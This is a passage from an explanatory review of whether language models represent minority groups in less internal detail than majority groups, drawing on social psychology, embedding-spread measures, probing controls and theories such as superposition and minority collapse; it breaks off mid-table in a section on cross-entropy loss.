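# Whether language models represent minority groups in less internal detail than majority groups

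## The question and its roots in research on human perception

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often describe members of some social groups more uniformly than members of others. Researchers call this homogeneity bias. It concerns how much the descriptions of a group differ from one another, whatever their content, so it is separate from stereotyped content, such as an association between Muslims and violence.

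Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*. They asked the July 2023 version of ChatGPT for 30-word texts about Americans of four racial or ethnic groups, 500 texts for each prompt. The most similar pair in the set were two stories about African American men that both begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and have a hero who inspires others to "embrace unity". Some other stories about African American men had little in common. On average, though, pairs of texts about African American men scored 0.12 on a standardized scale of similarity, while pairs about White American men scored −0.21, meaning that the texts about White men varied more. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, so the two sets of scores overlap heavily.

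Such a result does not show where the uniformity comes from. The model may represent some groups in less internal detail than others, or it may represent every group in equal detail but fail to use that detail when it writes.

### How a language model gets from text to words

A language model splits text into pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that can serve as the coordinates of a point in space. The model acquires these numbers as it is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with embeddings near one another.

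The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text, mixing in information from earlier positions. In the phrase "a Hmong nurse", the word "nurse" starts from the same embedding as in any other text, but after a few layers its hidden state also contains information about "Hmong". How much it contains depends on what the model learned about Hmong people in training.

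Internal granularity is how finely a model's internal representations distinguish the members or subgroups of a group. It has two aspects, and one can be high while the other is low. Within-group spread is how widely the representations of one group's members scatter. Subgroup separation is how well a representation distinguishes one subgroup or member from another. For example, hidden states could scatter widely because the sentences differ in length or style, yet contain little information that distinguishes a Hmong nurse in Minnesota from one in Laos.

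The readout is the final stage, in which hidden states become words. The model turns its final hidden state into a score for every piece in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Detail can be lost at this stage. Suppose the model gives the word "resilient" a probability of 60 percent for one member of a group and 90 percent for another. The hidden states distinguish the two people, but a system that always picks the most likely word will describe both as resilient. A model that makes no distinction among the members of a group can also still write varied stories about them, because the software usually picks words partly at random.

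For this reason, measuring generated text does not measure the model's internal representations, even when the method uses embeddings. Lee and colleagues computed their similarity scores by feeding ChatGPT's finished texts to BERT, a smaller and older language model, and comparing BERT's embeddings of them. The scores therefore describe ChatGPT's output, not its hidden states.

### Three claims that need different evidence

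The suspicion that language models capture minority groups less clearly than majority groups combines three claims. One, the representation claim, is that models represent minority groups in less internal detail. Testing this claim requires examining the models' embeddings and hidden states.

The causal claim is that this coarseness produces stereotyped output. A correlation between the two would not establish that claim. If writers seldom mention a group and mostly stereotype it when they do, a model trained on their text could represent the group coarsely and produce stereotyped output without either causing the other.

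The repair claim is that changing a model internally, such as by editing its hidden states while it runs (steering), works better than changing its output, such as by filtering or rewriting it. This could be true even if the causal claim is false, because editing the hidden states may make the output less stereotyped whatever the stereotype's cause.

Uniformity and stereotyping also need separate measures. A person can believe that accountants are cautious on average and also that they differ widely in caution. *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996), a review of more than 40 studies, reports a comparison of measurement techniques. People's estimates of how much a group's members vary on a trait were unrelated to their estimates of how well the group's stereotype fits it.

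### The outgroup homogeneity effect

Since about 1980, social psychologists have studied the human counterpart of homogeneity bias, the outgroup homogeneity effect, which is people's tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In one of the first experiments, George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed participants the behaviour of one group member and asked them to predict what the rest of the group would do. *Les stéréotypes et la variabilité perçue dans les groupes* (Chappe and Brauer, 2008) reports that participants generalized more strongly from the one person to the group when the group was not their own. Later studies found the effect for age groups, student majors and many other divisions, though on average it is small. The effect matters because people apply a stereotype more readily to an individual when they think the members of that individual's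 group are alike.

The most obvious explanation is exposure. In 1989 Patricia Linville, Gregory Fischer and Peter Salovey proposed that people store examples of each group in memory, including individuals they have met, subtypes and secondhand images. To judge how varied a group is, people recall some of these examples and compare them. They do this the same way for every group, but they have more examples of their own group, and more varied ones, so it seems more diverse. Under this account, the effect should disappear when people are equally familiar with both groups, and the results roughly matched that prediction. Participants showed the effect for age and for ethnic groups among students, but male and female students, who meet constantly, saw about as much variety in the other sex as in their own.

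Other researchers did find an effect between men and women, which suggests that exposure cannot be the whole explanation. Charles Judd and Bernadette Park argued that people store both a summary of a group and facts about its individual members. In their account, people consult only the summary when judging an outgroup, but also think of individuals, above all themselves, when judging their own group. In another study, Park, Carey Ryan and Judd asked business and engineering students to list the kinds of student in each major. The students listed more subgroups for their own major, and the larger that difference, the more alike students in the other major seemed to them. Asking people to think about a group's subgroups beforehand led them to judge the group as more varied. This is the human finding closest to the idea of internal granularity, because it ties perceived variety to the number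 of distinctions a person has available.

### Small groups and subordinate groups

People sometimes see their own group as more uniform than others. In 1987, Bernd Simon and Rupert Brown gave people a perceptual task, sorted them into groups supposedly based on their results, and told them how large each group was. Members of small groups saw their own group as the more uniform one. Simon and Brown's explanation was that being in a minority threatens self-esteem, and people respond by emphasizing their group's unity. The important result for language models comes from the control condition, where participants who belonged to neither group did not consistently see the smaller one as more uniform.

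Fabio Lorenzi-Cioldi emphasized status instead. In his experiments, people heard several speakers and later had to recall who had said what. High-status participants confused outgroup members with one another more than they confused members of their own group, but low-status participants did not. He concluded that everyone, including people of low status, follows a social norm of treating high-status people as individuals. On this account, subordinate groups (those of lower social status, whatever their size) look more alike even to their own members.

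Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002), in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, tested whether powerful groups really are more varied. They ran ten sessions of eight students. In each session they made four students "judges", who could raise the pay of the other four, the "workers". Everyone then rated everyone on nine-point trait scales. The workers' ratings of the judges covered a range of 2.30 points on average, against 1.94 for their fellow workers, while the judges' ratings showed no reliable difference between the groups. Guinote and colleagues then showed videotapes of the sessions to new participants and told only some of them who held the power. Even those who were not told gave the judges a wider range of ratings, 3.35 points against 2.83. Because these observers belonged to neither group and did not know which one held power, Guinote and colleagues concluded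 that the judges had actually differed more from one another in their behavior than the workers had. However, when the observers rated how similar each group's members were overall, the difference between the groups was not significant.

If that conclusion holds outside the laboratory, some of the uniformity in model-written text might be accurate, because the training text records people whose circumstances leave them less room to differ. Only a comparison with real members of the groups can rule this out.

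Chappe and Brauer also dispute the status account directly. They found almost no support for the idea that a group's relative size or status changes the outgroup homogeneity effect, and they cite results in the opposite direction, such as a study in which young Black Americans showed the effect more strongly than their White peers. An earlier experiment by Brauer (2001) also found no evidence that high-status groups show it more. Markus Brauer wrote or co-wrote all three of these critical papers, so they are not independent. Still, whether people see subordinate groups as more alike is unsettled, and it would be a mistake to assume that models have merely copied this tendency from people.

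### Measuring the representation instead of the judgement

All these studies rely on what people report or remember. *Neural adaptation to faces reveals racial outgroup homogeneity effects in early perception* (Hughes, Camp and colleagues, 2019) measured brain responses instead. Brain cells respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, and their response recovers when the stimulus changes. If the response in a brain region barely recovers when one face replaces another, the region is processing the two faces as much the same.

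White participants viewed blocks of six faces, all White or all Black, in a brain scanner. The researchers morphed the photos to vary the difference among the six faces across five levels, from the same face shown six times to six separate people. In the 17 participants with usable data, activity in the face-selective areas of the right hemisphere rose more steeply with physical difference for White faces than for Black ones, and levelled off at a higher point. The two sets of images did not differ on a standard measure of pixel-level similarity. These areas therefore seemed less sensitive to variation among Black faces, even before participants were asked for their opinions about them.

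Outside the scanner, participants also needed slightly more physical difference among Black faces (65 percent, against 62 percent for White faces) before they judged a set to be more different than similar. Participants with a larger racial gap in brain response did not reliably show a larger gap in judgement, though Hughes and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to detect such a link. The result still illustrates how a study can find differences in both representation and behaviour without evidence that one causes the other, which is why the causal claim needs more support than the representation claim.

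A preregistered study by Reggev, Brodie and colleagues (2020), *Human Face-Selective Cortex Does Not Distinguish between Members of a Racial Outgroup*, supports the main finding. In 29 White participants, a face-selective area distinguished between individuals only when the faces were White. But both experiments had only White participants, so neither could fully separate the effect of the viewer's race from the effect of the particular faces shown. *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races* compared Asian and White participants and found that the adaptation depended on the race of the faces, not the race of the viewer. Similarly, a model's representations of a group may look tightly packed because of the sentences the researcher chose.

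### What "minority" means for a machine

A language model belongs to no race, age group or nation, so it has no obvious ingroup. It therefore lacks the self in Judd and Park's account and the threatened self-esteem in Simon and Brown's. *They're All the Same!... but for Several Different Reasons* (Rubin and Badea, 2012) lists four influences on how varied a group seems: the perceiver's own group, the group's real variability, its social position, and where its average lies on a trait. Only the first lacks a direct counterpart in a model, but the people who wrote the training text can substitute for it. If most of them came from dominant groups, a model could absorb their view of outsiders.

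The exposure account is the easiest to apply to language models, with mentions in text taking the place of people met. But "minority" could then mean a group with few people, one with low status, or one that the training text seldom mentions. A group that fits one of these descriptions usually fits all three, so the informative cases are the exceptions, such as apartheid South Africa, where, as Guinote and colleagues note, the White minority held both the status and the power.

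| Comparison | If headcount matters | If status matters | If mentions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men in the United States | Little or no difference | Women coarser | Coarser for whichever the text describes less |
| White and Black South Africans under apartheid | White South Africans coarser | Black South Africans coarser | Coarser for whichever the text describes less |
| A large nation that English text rarely describes and a small one it often does | Small nation coarser | No difference if their status is equal | Large nation coarser |

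Counting how often a group is named can understate how often its members appear in text. English-language writers often leave a White character's race unstated, so the phrase "White American" may be uncommon even in text that describes many White Americans. A model could then have been trained on many examples of the group but comparatively few uses of its name, and a prompt that uses the name may not elicit everything the model has learned about the group.

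## How variety inside a representation is measured

Researchers measure within-group spread by feeding a model sentences that mention a group's members and recording one layer's hidden state for each mention. These hidden states form a cloud of n points, written x₁ to xₙ, in a space that has 768 dimensions for BERT. Several formulas summarize how widely the points scatter, and they can give conflicting results for the same cloud. Subgroup separation and variety in the output each need their own measure.

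### Four measures of spread

Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average, over all pairs of points, of the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

A high value means the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) applied the formula to the hidden states of a single word in different sentences. Lee and colleagues applied it to embeddings of finished texts, with 124,750 pairs for each prompt. Each text belongs to 499 of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Lee and colleagues' statistical model treated the pairs as independent, which makes its margins of error too small.

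The radius of the smallest enclosing ball is the distance from the best possible centre c to the farthest point:

$$r = \min_{c}\, \max_i \|x_i - c\|$$

Only the outermost points affect the ball's size, so one odd sentence can enlarge it. Adding mentions can never shrink it, so a comparison between groups needs the same number of mentions for each.

The trace of the covariance matrix is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean, with n − 1 as the divisor:

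$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2$$

Total variance is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, and every point contributes to it. A coordinate with unusually large values can dominate the sum, so researchers often first rescale the coordinates to have equal variance across the whole dataset. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) applied this measure to text by adding up the variances of 67 standardized linguistic features.

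Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud extends. It is always possible to rotate the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The variances along the new axes are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and q_k is the share of the total variance that falls on axis k. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big)$$

The effective rank is 5 if the variance is split equally among five directions and absent from the rest, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies in one direction. Roy and Vetterli introduced the measure in *The Effective Rank* (2007) and proved that multiplying every number in the matrix by a constant leaves the effective rank unchanged. Shrinking a cloud to a tenth of its size therefore doesn't change its effective rank, so the measure cannot replace the trace or the radius.

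A related measure, the participation ratio, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It also equals 5 when five directions have equal shares. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that it is never larger than the effective rank.

Papers also differ in what they put into the effective rank formula. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports two versions. One, called RankMe, uses the raw hidden states, and the other first subtracts the mean and standardizes each coordinate. Only the second isolates variation around the mean, because RankMe also depends on the mean itself.

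### A worked example

Suppose a model represents three members of group A by vectors of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and three members of group B by vectors at 0, 10 and 20 degrees. The pairwise cosines for group A are 0.866, 0.866 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.744. The last row of the table shows group A after adding (3, 0) to each of its vectors.

| Points | Mean cosine | Ball radius | Trace | Effective rank |
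|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 0°, 30°, 60° | 0.744 | 0.500 | 0.256 | 1.12 |
| Group B: 0°, 10°, 20° | 0.970 | 0.174 | 0.030 | 1.02 |
| Group A plus (3, 0) | 0.985 | 0.500 | 0.256 | 1.12 |

In the first two rows, group A is more varied by every measure. For vectors of length 1, the trace is exactly 1 minus the mean cosine, so those two measures always rank the groups in the same order. Both effective ranks are close to 1 because each set of three points lies almost on a straight line.

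Adding (3, 0) to each of group A's points moves them away from the origin but not relative to one another, so their covariance, radius and effective rank stay the same. However, the points now span about 14 degrees instead of 60 when measured from the origin, and their mean cosine rises to 0.985. By cosine alone, group A now looks more uniform than group B, although its trace is still more than eight times group B's. RankMe also falls, from 1.86 to 1.35.

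If both groups receive the same offset, cosine still ranks them correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.226 to 0.013. Researchers could easily mistake a gap that small for noise.

### Spread and separation can come apart

The usual measure of subgroup separation is the accuracy of a probe. A researcher trains a simple classifier to predict the subgroup from the hidden state, then tests it on m mentions that it did not see in training:

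$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of the } m \text{ mentions classified correctly}}{m}$$

With ten equally common subgroups, guessing would give 0.10.

A group's total variance is the variance between its subgroups plus the variance within them. Only the variance between subgroups helps a probe tell them apart, so total variance can rise while the subgroups become harder to distinguish. Suppose two equally common subgroups have means of −1 and +1 on a line, and the mentions of each follow a bell curve around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total variance is 1.25, and the best possible probe is right 98 percent of the time. If the standard deviation rises to 2, perhaps because the sentences differ more in style, the total variance rises to 5 and the best possible accuracy falls to 69 percent.

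This also happens in real embeddings, where a rare word's mentions form a tight cloud that makes the word easier to tell from others. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained probes to identify which of 1,000 words a BERT embedding came from, using one training example per word. The error rate was 3 percent for rare words, which occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in BERT's training text, and 40 percent for words that occurred more than 10 million times. The rare words also had smaller enclosing balls, as did rarer country names in the same paper.

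A tight cluster of hidden states for a small ethnic group's name does not show that the model fails to distinguish the group from its neighbours. High accuracy on this probe shows that the hidden state preserves which word was in the input. This is a much weaker property than distinguishing the people the word refers to, so high accuracy does not show that the model encodes much about the group.

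### Variety in the output

The probability of differentiation applies to words that a model writes. If p_k is the share of completions that use word k, then

$$PD = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two completions drawn at random, with replacement, are different. It equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of completions that each word takes. Five equally common words give 0.80. If one word takes 60 percent of the completions and four others take 10 percent each, the index is 0.60. The participation ratio also uses a sum of squared shares, but they are shares of variance.

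*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the measure to single words and short expressions from GPT-4, partly to avoid using a second model's embeddings, which might add their own bias. However, the measure treats any two distinct words as equally different, so the pair "nurse" and "doctor" adds as much variety as "nurse" and "volcano".

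Variety can also be computed from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, before the software picks one. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) did this for six models writing stories about four groups. This method removes the randomness of picking words, but it still measures the output rather than the hidden states.

### Offsets and oversized coordinates

Real models show an offset like the one in the worked example. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Ethayarajh found that the hidden states of two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, and close to 1 in the last layer. Hidden states from all three models in the study occupied a narrow cone instead of spreading out in every direction. A cosine of 0.95 between two mentions of a word is therefore hard to interpret without the average for random words. If that average is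 0.99, the two mentions are unusually different.

Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the random-word average for the same layer. The corrected score shows whether a group's mentions are more alike than arbitrary words, but the correction does not fix a comparison between groups, because subtracting the same number from both groups' scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. If one group's cloud lies farther from the origin than the other's, the reversal in the example remains after the correction.

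*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split cosine similarity into each coordinate's contribution and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the total. Two groups could therefore differ in cosine similarity because of a few coordinates that have little connection to meaning. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) lists earlier remedies, such as standardizing every coordinate or removing the few strongest directions. It also reports that measures that limit the influence of large coordinates outperform cosine similarity on embedding models with crowded spaces.

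### Word frequency

Even without an offset, cosine similarity depends on how common a word is. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labeled for whether the word has the same meaning in both. They computed the cosine between BERT's two embeddings of the word and estimated how often the word appeared in BERT's training text. More frequent words had lower cosines, whether or not the meaning matched. The effect persisted after they controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether its form was identical in both sentences.

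The errors were large for common words. In the most frequent tenth of the examples, the experts had judged 54 percent of pairs to have the same meaning, but a classifier based on cosine, with its threshold tuned on the training data, labeled 25 percent that way. The effect also appeared between different words in a second dataset, which had human similarity ratings from 1 to 10. Frequency explained only about 13 percent of the variation in cosine in the first dataset, so other factors also influence it.

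Zhou and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Across 39,621 words with ten mentions each, the radius of the ball enclosing a word's mentions rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency, at a correlation of 0.62. In two dimensions, a ball of radius r whose centre lies at distance d from the origin spans an angle of 2 arcsin(r/d). A bigger ball spans a wider angle, so more of its points are too far from a fixed vector at its edge to count as similar. This argument covers comparisons between different words but, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, does not explain why mentions of the same common word have low cosines with one another.

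If a model's training text seldom mentions a minority group, cosine similarity will tend to make mentions of that group look more alike than mentions of a frequently mentioned group, even where human readers would see equal variety. Adjusting for frequency afterwards helps little. When the researchers added frequency to a model that predicted human ratings from cosine similarity, the share of variation it explained rose only from 44.3 to 44.6 percent.

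On the exposure account, rarity makes a representation coarse, so controlling for frequency would remove the effect under study. Group names can instead be compared with equally rare words that have nothing to do with social groups. If the name of a small ethnic group has the same spread as an equally rare name for a plant or a tool, its low spread is a property of rare words in general. If its spread is even lower, something other than frequency is contributing, such as repetitive contexts or the group's status.

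### Sample size

Studies tend to have fewer sentences mentioning groups that appear rarely in text, which lowers estimates of dimension for those groups. A set of n points can vary around its mean in at most n − 1 directions, so the representations of 20 mentions cannot have an effective rank above 19.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives the bias in the participation ratio. The formula averages products of values from several examples, and some of those products use the same example more than once. These products do not estimate the intended quantity, and they make up a larger share of the average when there are few examples. The paper corrects for this by averaging only the products in which all the examples are distinct.

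Small samples bias the ordinary estimate downward. For a cloud that spreads equally in 50 directions, the estimate is about 25 from 50 examples and about 45 from 500, so two groups with identical representations but these different sample sizes would appear to differ almost twofold. Equal sample sizes remove this false difference, but the estimates can still understate real ones. With 50 examples each, a cloud with 50 equal directions and one with 100 give estimates of about 25 and 33, so the second appears only a third larger than the first instead of twice as large.

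Chun and colleagues tested the correction on Meta's Llama 3, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The ordinary estimate changed with the number of sentences, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. With 48 sentences per language, the ordinary estimate was much too low but still followed the general rise and fall of dimension across layers.

A probe may be less accurate for a rare group simply because it had too few training examples, so a fair comparison uses the same number of mentions of each group for training and testing.

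### Spelling

A probe can succeed by using the spelling of a name. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) trained probes on 18 open models to identify which of ten mythologies a figure such as Zeus or the Finnish Ukko comes from. They also trained a classifier on only short sequences of letters from the names, without a language model. It was right 59.6 percent of the time with names in the Latin alphabet and 80.4 percent with names in their native scripts, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

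For one of the 18 models, Gemma-4-E2B, the probe reached about 61 percent accuracy, six times the rate of guessing, but was not reliably better than the spelling classifier. Probes on the other 17 models did beat the spelling classifier. Probes for social groups carry a similar risk, since surnames can reveal national or ethnic origin. A probe that separates Somali from Yoruba names may show only that the names are spelled differently.

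### Real differences in variety

Groups also differ in how varied their members really are, so an accurate model would not give every group the same variety. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) examined answers to an abortion question in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. In 40 percent of the demographic subgroups, more than 95 percent of respondents gave the same answer. The share of subgroups with that much agreement rose to 80 percent when GPT-4 answered as their members, so the model overstated a uniformity that was partly real. Some of the agreement in the human data may be due to chance, since a subgroup with few respondents can easily be unanimous.

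### The controls a sound test needs

- **Matched frequency and context.** The researcher places the groups' names in the same sentences, uses equal numbers of mentions, and compares each name with others that are about as common, including names unrelated to social groups. Where developers do not publish the training text, frequency has to come from a substitute. Even for BERT, Zhou and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia and a collection of books.

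- **Several measures.** At least one should ignore offsets, as the trace and the radius do, and at least one should test separation. Changing the embedding model is not enough. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with six other choices of model or layer, and the racial gap held each time, but all six used cosine similarity.

- **Shuffled labels.** A probe trained on randomly reassigned labels shows how much accuracy the procedure yields when there is nothing to learn. It cannot expose a probe that relies on spelling, because shuffling breaks the link between spelling and label too, so a spelling classifier has to run alongside it. For measures of spread, the researcher can shuffle the group labels of whole texts many times and recompute the gap. This also avoids treating overlapping pairs as independent.

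- **A human reference for actual variety.** For generated text, this can be the spread of answers or writing from real members. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* compared its models with a range obtained by resampling human texts. The models tended to be less varied in four of five kinds of text but more varied in transcribed speech. Hidden states have no human counterpart in the same units, so the reference has to enter through the input. A researcher can feed the model self-descriptions by real members of each group, ask people to rate how much the descriptions differ, and test whether equal human-rated differences produce equal distances inside the model.

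## Theoretical reasons to expect coarser representations of rare groups

Most theoretical arguments for coarse representation are based on a model's limited capacity and on how rarely its training text mentions some groups. Another argument is based on who wrote the text.

### Limited room for rare features

Researchers often describe a hidden state as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is about Hmong people", that the network represents as a direction in the space of hidden states. There are far more useful features than dimensions, so a network can keep its feature directions perpendicular only if it leaves most features out. The alternative is superposition, in which features share dimensions and their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions also appear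 slightly active.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in a tiny network that compresses n feature values x into m numbers h and then tries to restore them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Column W_i of the matrix is the direction for feature i, and its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it does not. Suppose that all features matter equally, that only one is active at a time, with a value of 1, and that none of the offsets b is positive. If p_i is how often feature i is active, the average error is

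$$\sum_i p_i \Big[ \big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2 \Big]$$

The first term is the error from representing a feature badly or not at all, and the second is interference. Leaving out a rare feature adds little to the loss, because its p_i is small. Including it can add more, because common features that overlap with it will activate it by mistake, and those errors are weighted by the common features' larger weights.

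In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When each feature was active 5 percent of the time, their vectors formed a regular pentagon. As Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the other four vectors moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, its vector shrank abruptly to zero.

The feature disappeared because it was rare relative to the others. When all features become rarer, the network can store more of them because they rarely interfere with each other. A network may therefore drop a small group's features in favor of more common ones, even when the training set is very large.

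The network also sometimes merged features that always occurred together, storing their sum and losing the difference between them. If a language model did this with "Somali" and "refugee", it would both acquire a stereotype and lose detail. However, the toy network merged such pairs only when they were fairly common, and kept them separate when they were active 5 percent of the time or less. Features that never occurred together, as is roughly true of a group's subgroups, tended to get opposite directions, which keeps them easy to distinguish.

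Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, likewise presents its diagram of which features share dimensions as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every model. Even the toy network does not always lose features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, where some features are lost, from full representation, where all of them are represented in superposition. Which one occurs depends on the data and the network's width, so a wide enough model might keep the features of small groups.

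### Rare concepts in a real model

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn to break hidden states down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had their own feature, while rare ones often had none. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of features in use. For the largest autoencoder, with about 12 million features in use, that is a little less than once per 12 million pieces of text.

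This fits the capacity argument, but the limit may lie in the autoencoder. Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 percent of them. Because the autoencoder's training data resembled Sonnet's, the experiment could not separate the effect of rarity in one from the effect of rarity in the other. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar failure with bird photographs, where an autoencoder learned no separate feature for purple underparts because too few of the birds had them.

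A model can also represent something without a dedicated feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. Similarly, a model could represent a Hmong nurse in Minnesota by combining features for "Hmong", "nurse" and "Minnesota". Most of what distinguishes two people, such as occupation, age or temperament, applies to every group, so a model can learn it from text about anyone. But it has to learn a group's own subdivisions, such as clans or dialects, from text about that group. A model with limited capacity should therefore lose detail about those subdivisions first, and may keep most of the detail that distinguishes individuals.

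### Minority collapse

Like a language model, a classifier ends in a readout that scores each class using the hidden state and a vector for that class. If two classes have identical vectors, they receive the same probability for every input. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted that rare classes end up with identical vectors, and named this minority collapse.

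Their analysis covers only the last layer. It lets each training example's hidden state take any value, subject to a cap on the average squared length of the hidden states and another on that of the class vectors, and finds the values that minimize the loss. Each common class has n_A examples and each rare class has n_B, so the imbalance ratio is R = n_A/n_B.

When R is 1 and there are ten classes, the vectors spread out as evenly as possible, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two. As R increases, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together, and at a finite threshold they become identical. This threshold is lower when the caps are tighter or there are fewer rare classes. Fang and colleagues found it numerically but proved only that the vectors merge as R goes to infinity. Hong and Ling (2023) later derived a sharp threshold for a closely related setting in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained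 Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) expressed one in terms of the sample counts and training settings. Hong and Ling also argue that imbalance matters less as the whole dataset grows.

Fang and colleagues confirmed the prediction in image classifiers with ten classes. In one test, they kept five or six training images per rare class and added images only to the common classes. Accuracy on the rare classes still fell when each common class had 1,000 times as many images as each rare class.

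Predicting the next word is also classification, where each piece of the vocabulary is a class. The imbalance is extreme, as Zhou and colleagues' word frequencies show. But Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list several ways in which language models depart from the classifier setting. Their own small models, trained on children's stories, had far more classes (29,233) than dimensions (at most 1,024). The same context often had several correct continuations, and training ended long before the loss approached zero. Even so, in larger models, hidden states that preceded the same next word clustered more tightly relative to the distance between clusters. Wu and Papyan averaged this measure over the vocabulary, so it does not show whether the representations of rare words merge.

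Even a complete merger would have limited consequences for social groups, because the merged classes are words. If the output vectors for "Hmong" and "Mien" became identical, a model could no longer choose sensibly between the two names when writing. It could still describe a Hmong person in varied ways, since descriptions consist mostly of common words. Minority collapse therefore predicts confusion between small groups more than uniform descriptions of one group. Zhou and colleagues found that probes identify rare words more accurately than common ones, which is evidence against a merger when a model reads a name.

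### Low-rank simplicity bias

Low-rank simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find solutions that use few directions even when the network has room for more. Suppose 60 percent of texts are about group A and 1 percent are about group B. Each group has two equally common subgroups, which a model could place at +1 and −1 along a separate direction, with texts about anyone else at 0. The variance is 0.60 along group A's direction and 0.01 along group B's. If the model learns directions in order of decreasing variance, it will learn to distinguish group A's subgroups much earlier and might stop before it learns to distinguish group B's.

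The evidence is strongest for networks simpler than language models. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that several studies have established simplicity bias for linear networks, which have no non-linear step such as ReLU. When their weights start small enough, these networks learn greedily, starting with low-rank solutions and increasing the rank. The paper calls work on non-linear networks rather sparse. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that when two-layer networks start with small weights, their learned features cluster around a few directions early in training, no matter how wide the hidden layer is. For one family of datasets, the bias grew stronger later in training.

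Language models have many layers and train for far longer. One percent of a trillion words is still ten billion words, so the argument better supports the idea that models learn rare distinctions late than that they lose them permanently. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, propose the bias as a reason models gave more uniform answers after further training on survey data from 14 countries, but they say their analysis is not a rigorous causal test.

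### Does cross-entropy reward the likeliest answer?

Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that this loss rewards models for producing likelier text, and so erases differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women.

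The argument has a gap. Suppose 60 percent of a group's members answer yes to a question and 40 percent answer no, and a model gives yes a probability of q. Its expected loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

| Probability of "yes" | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

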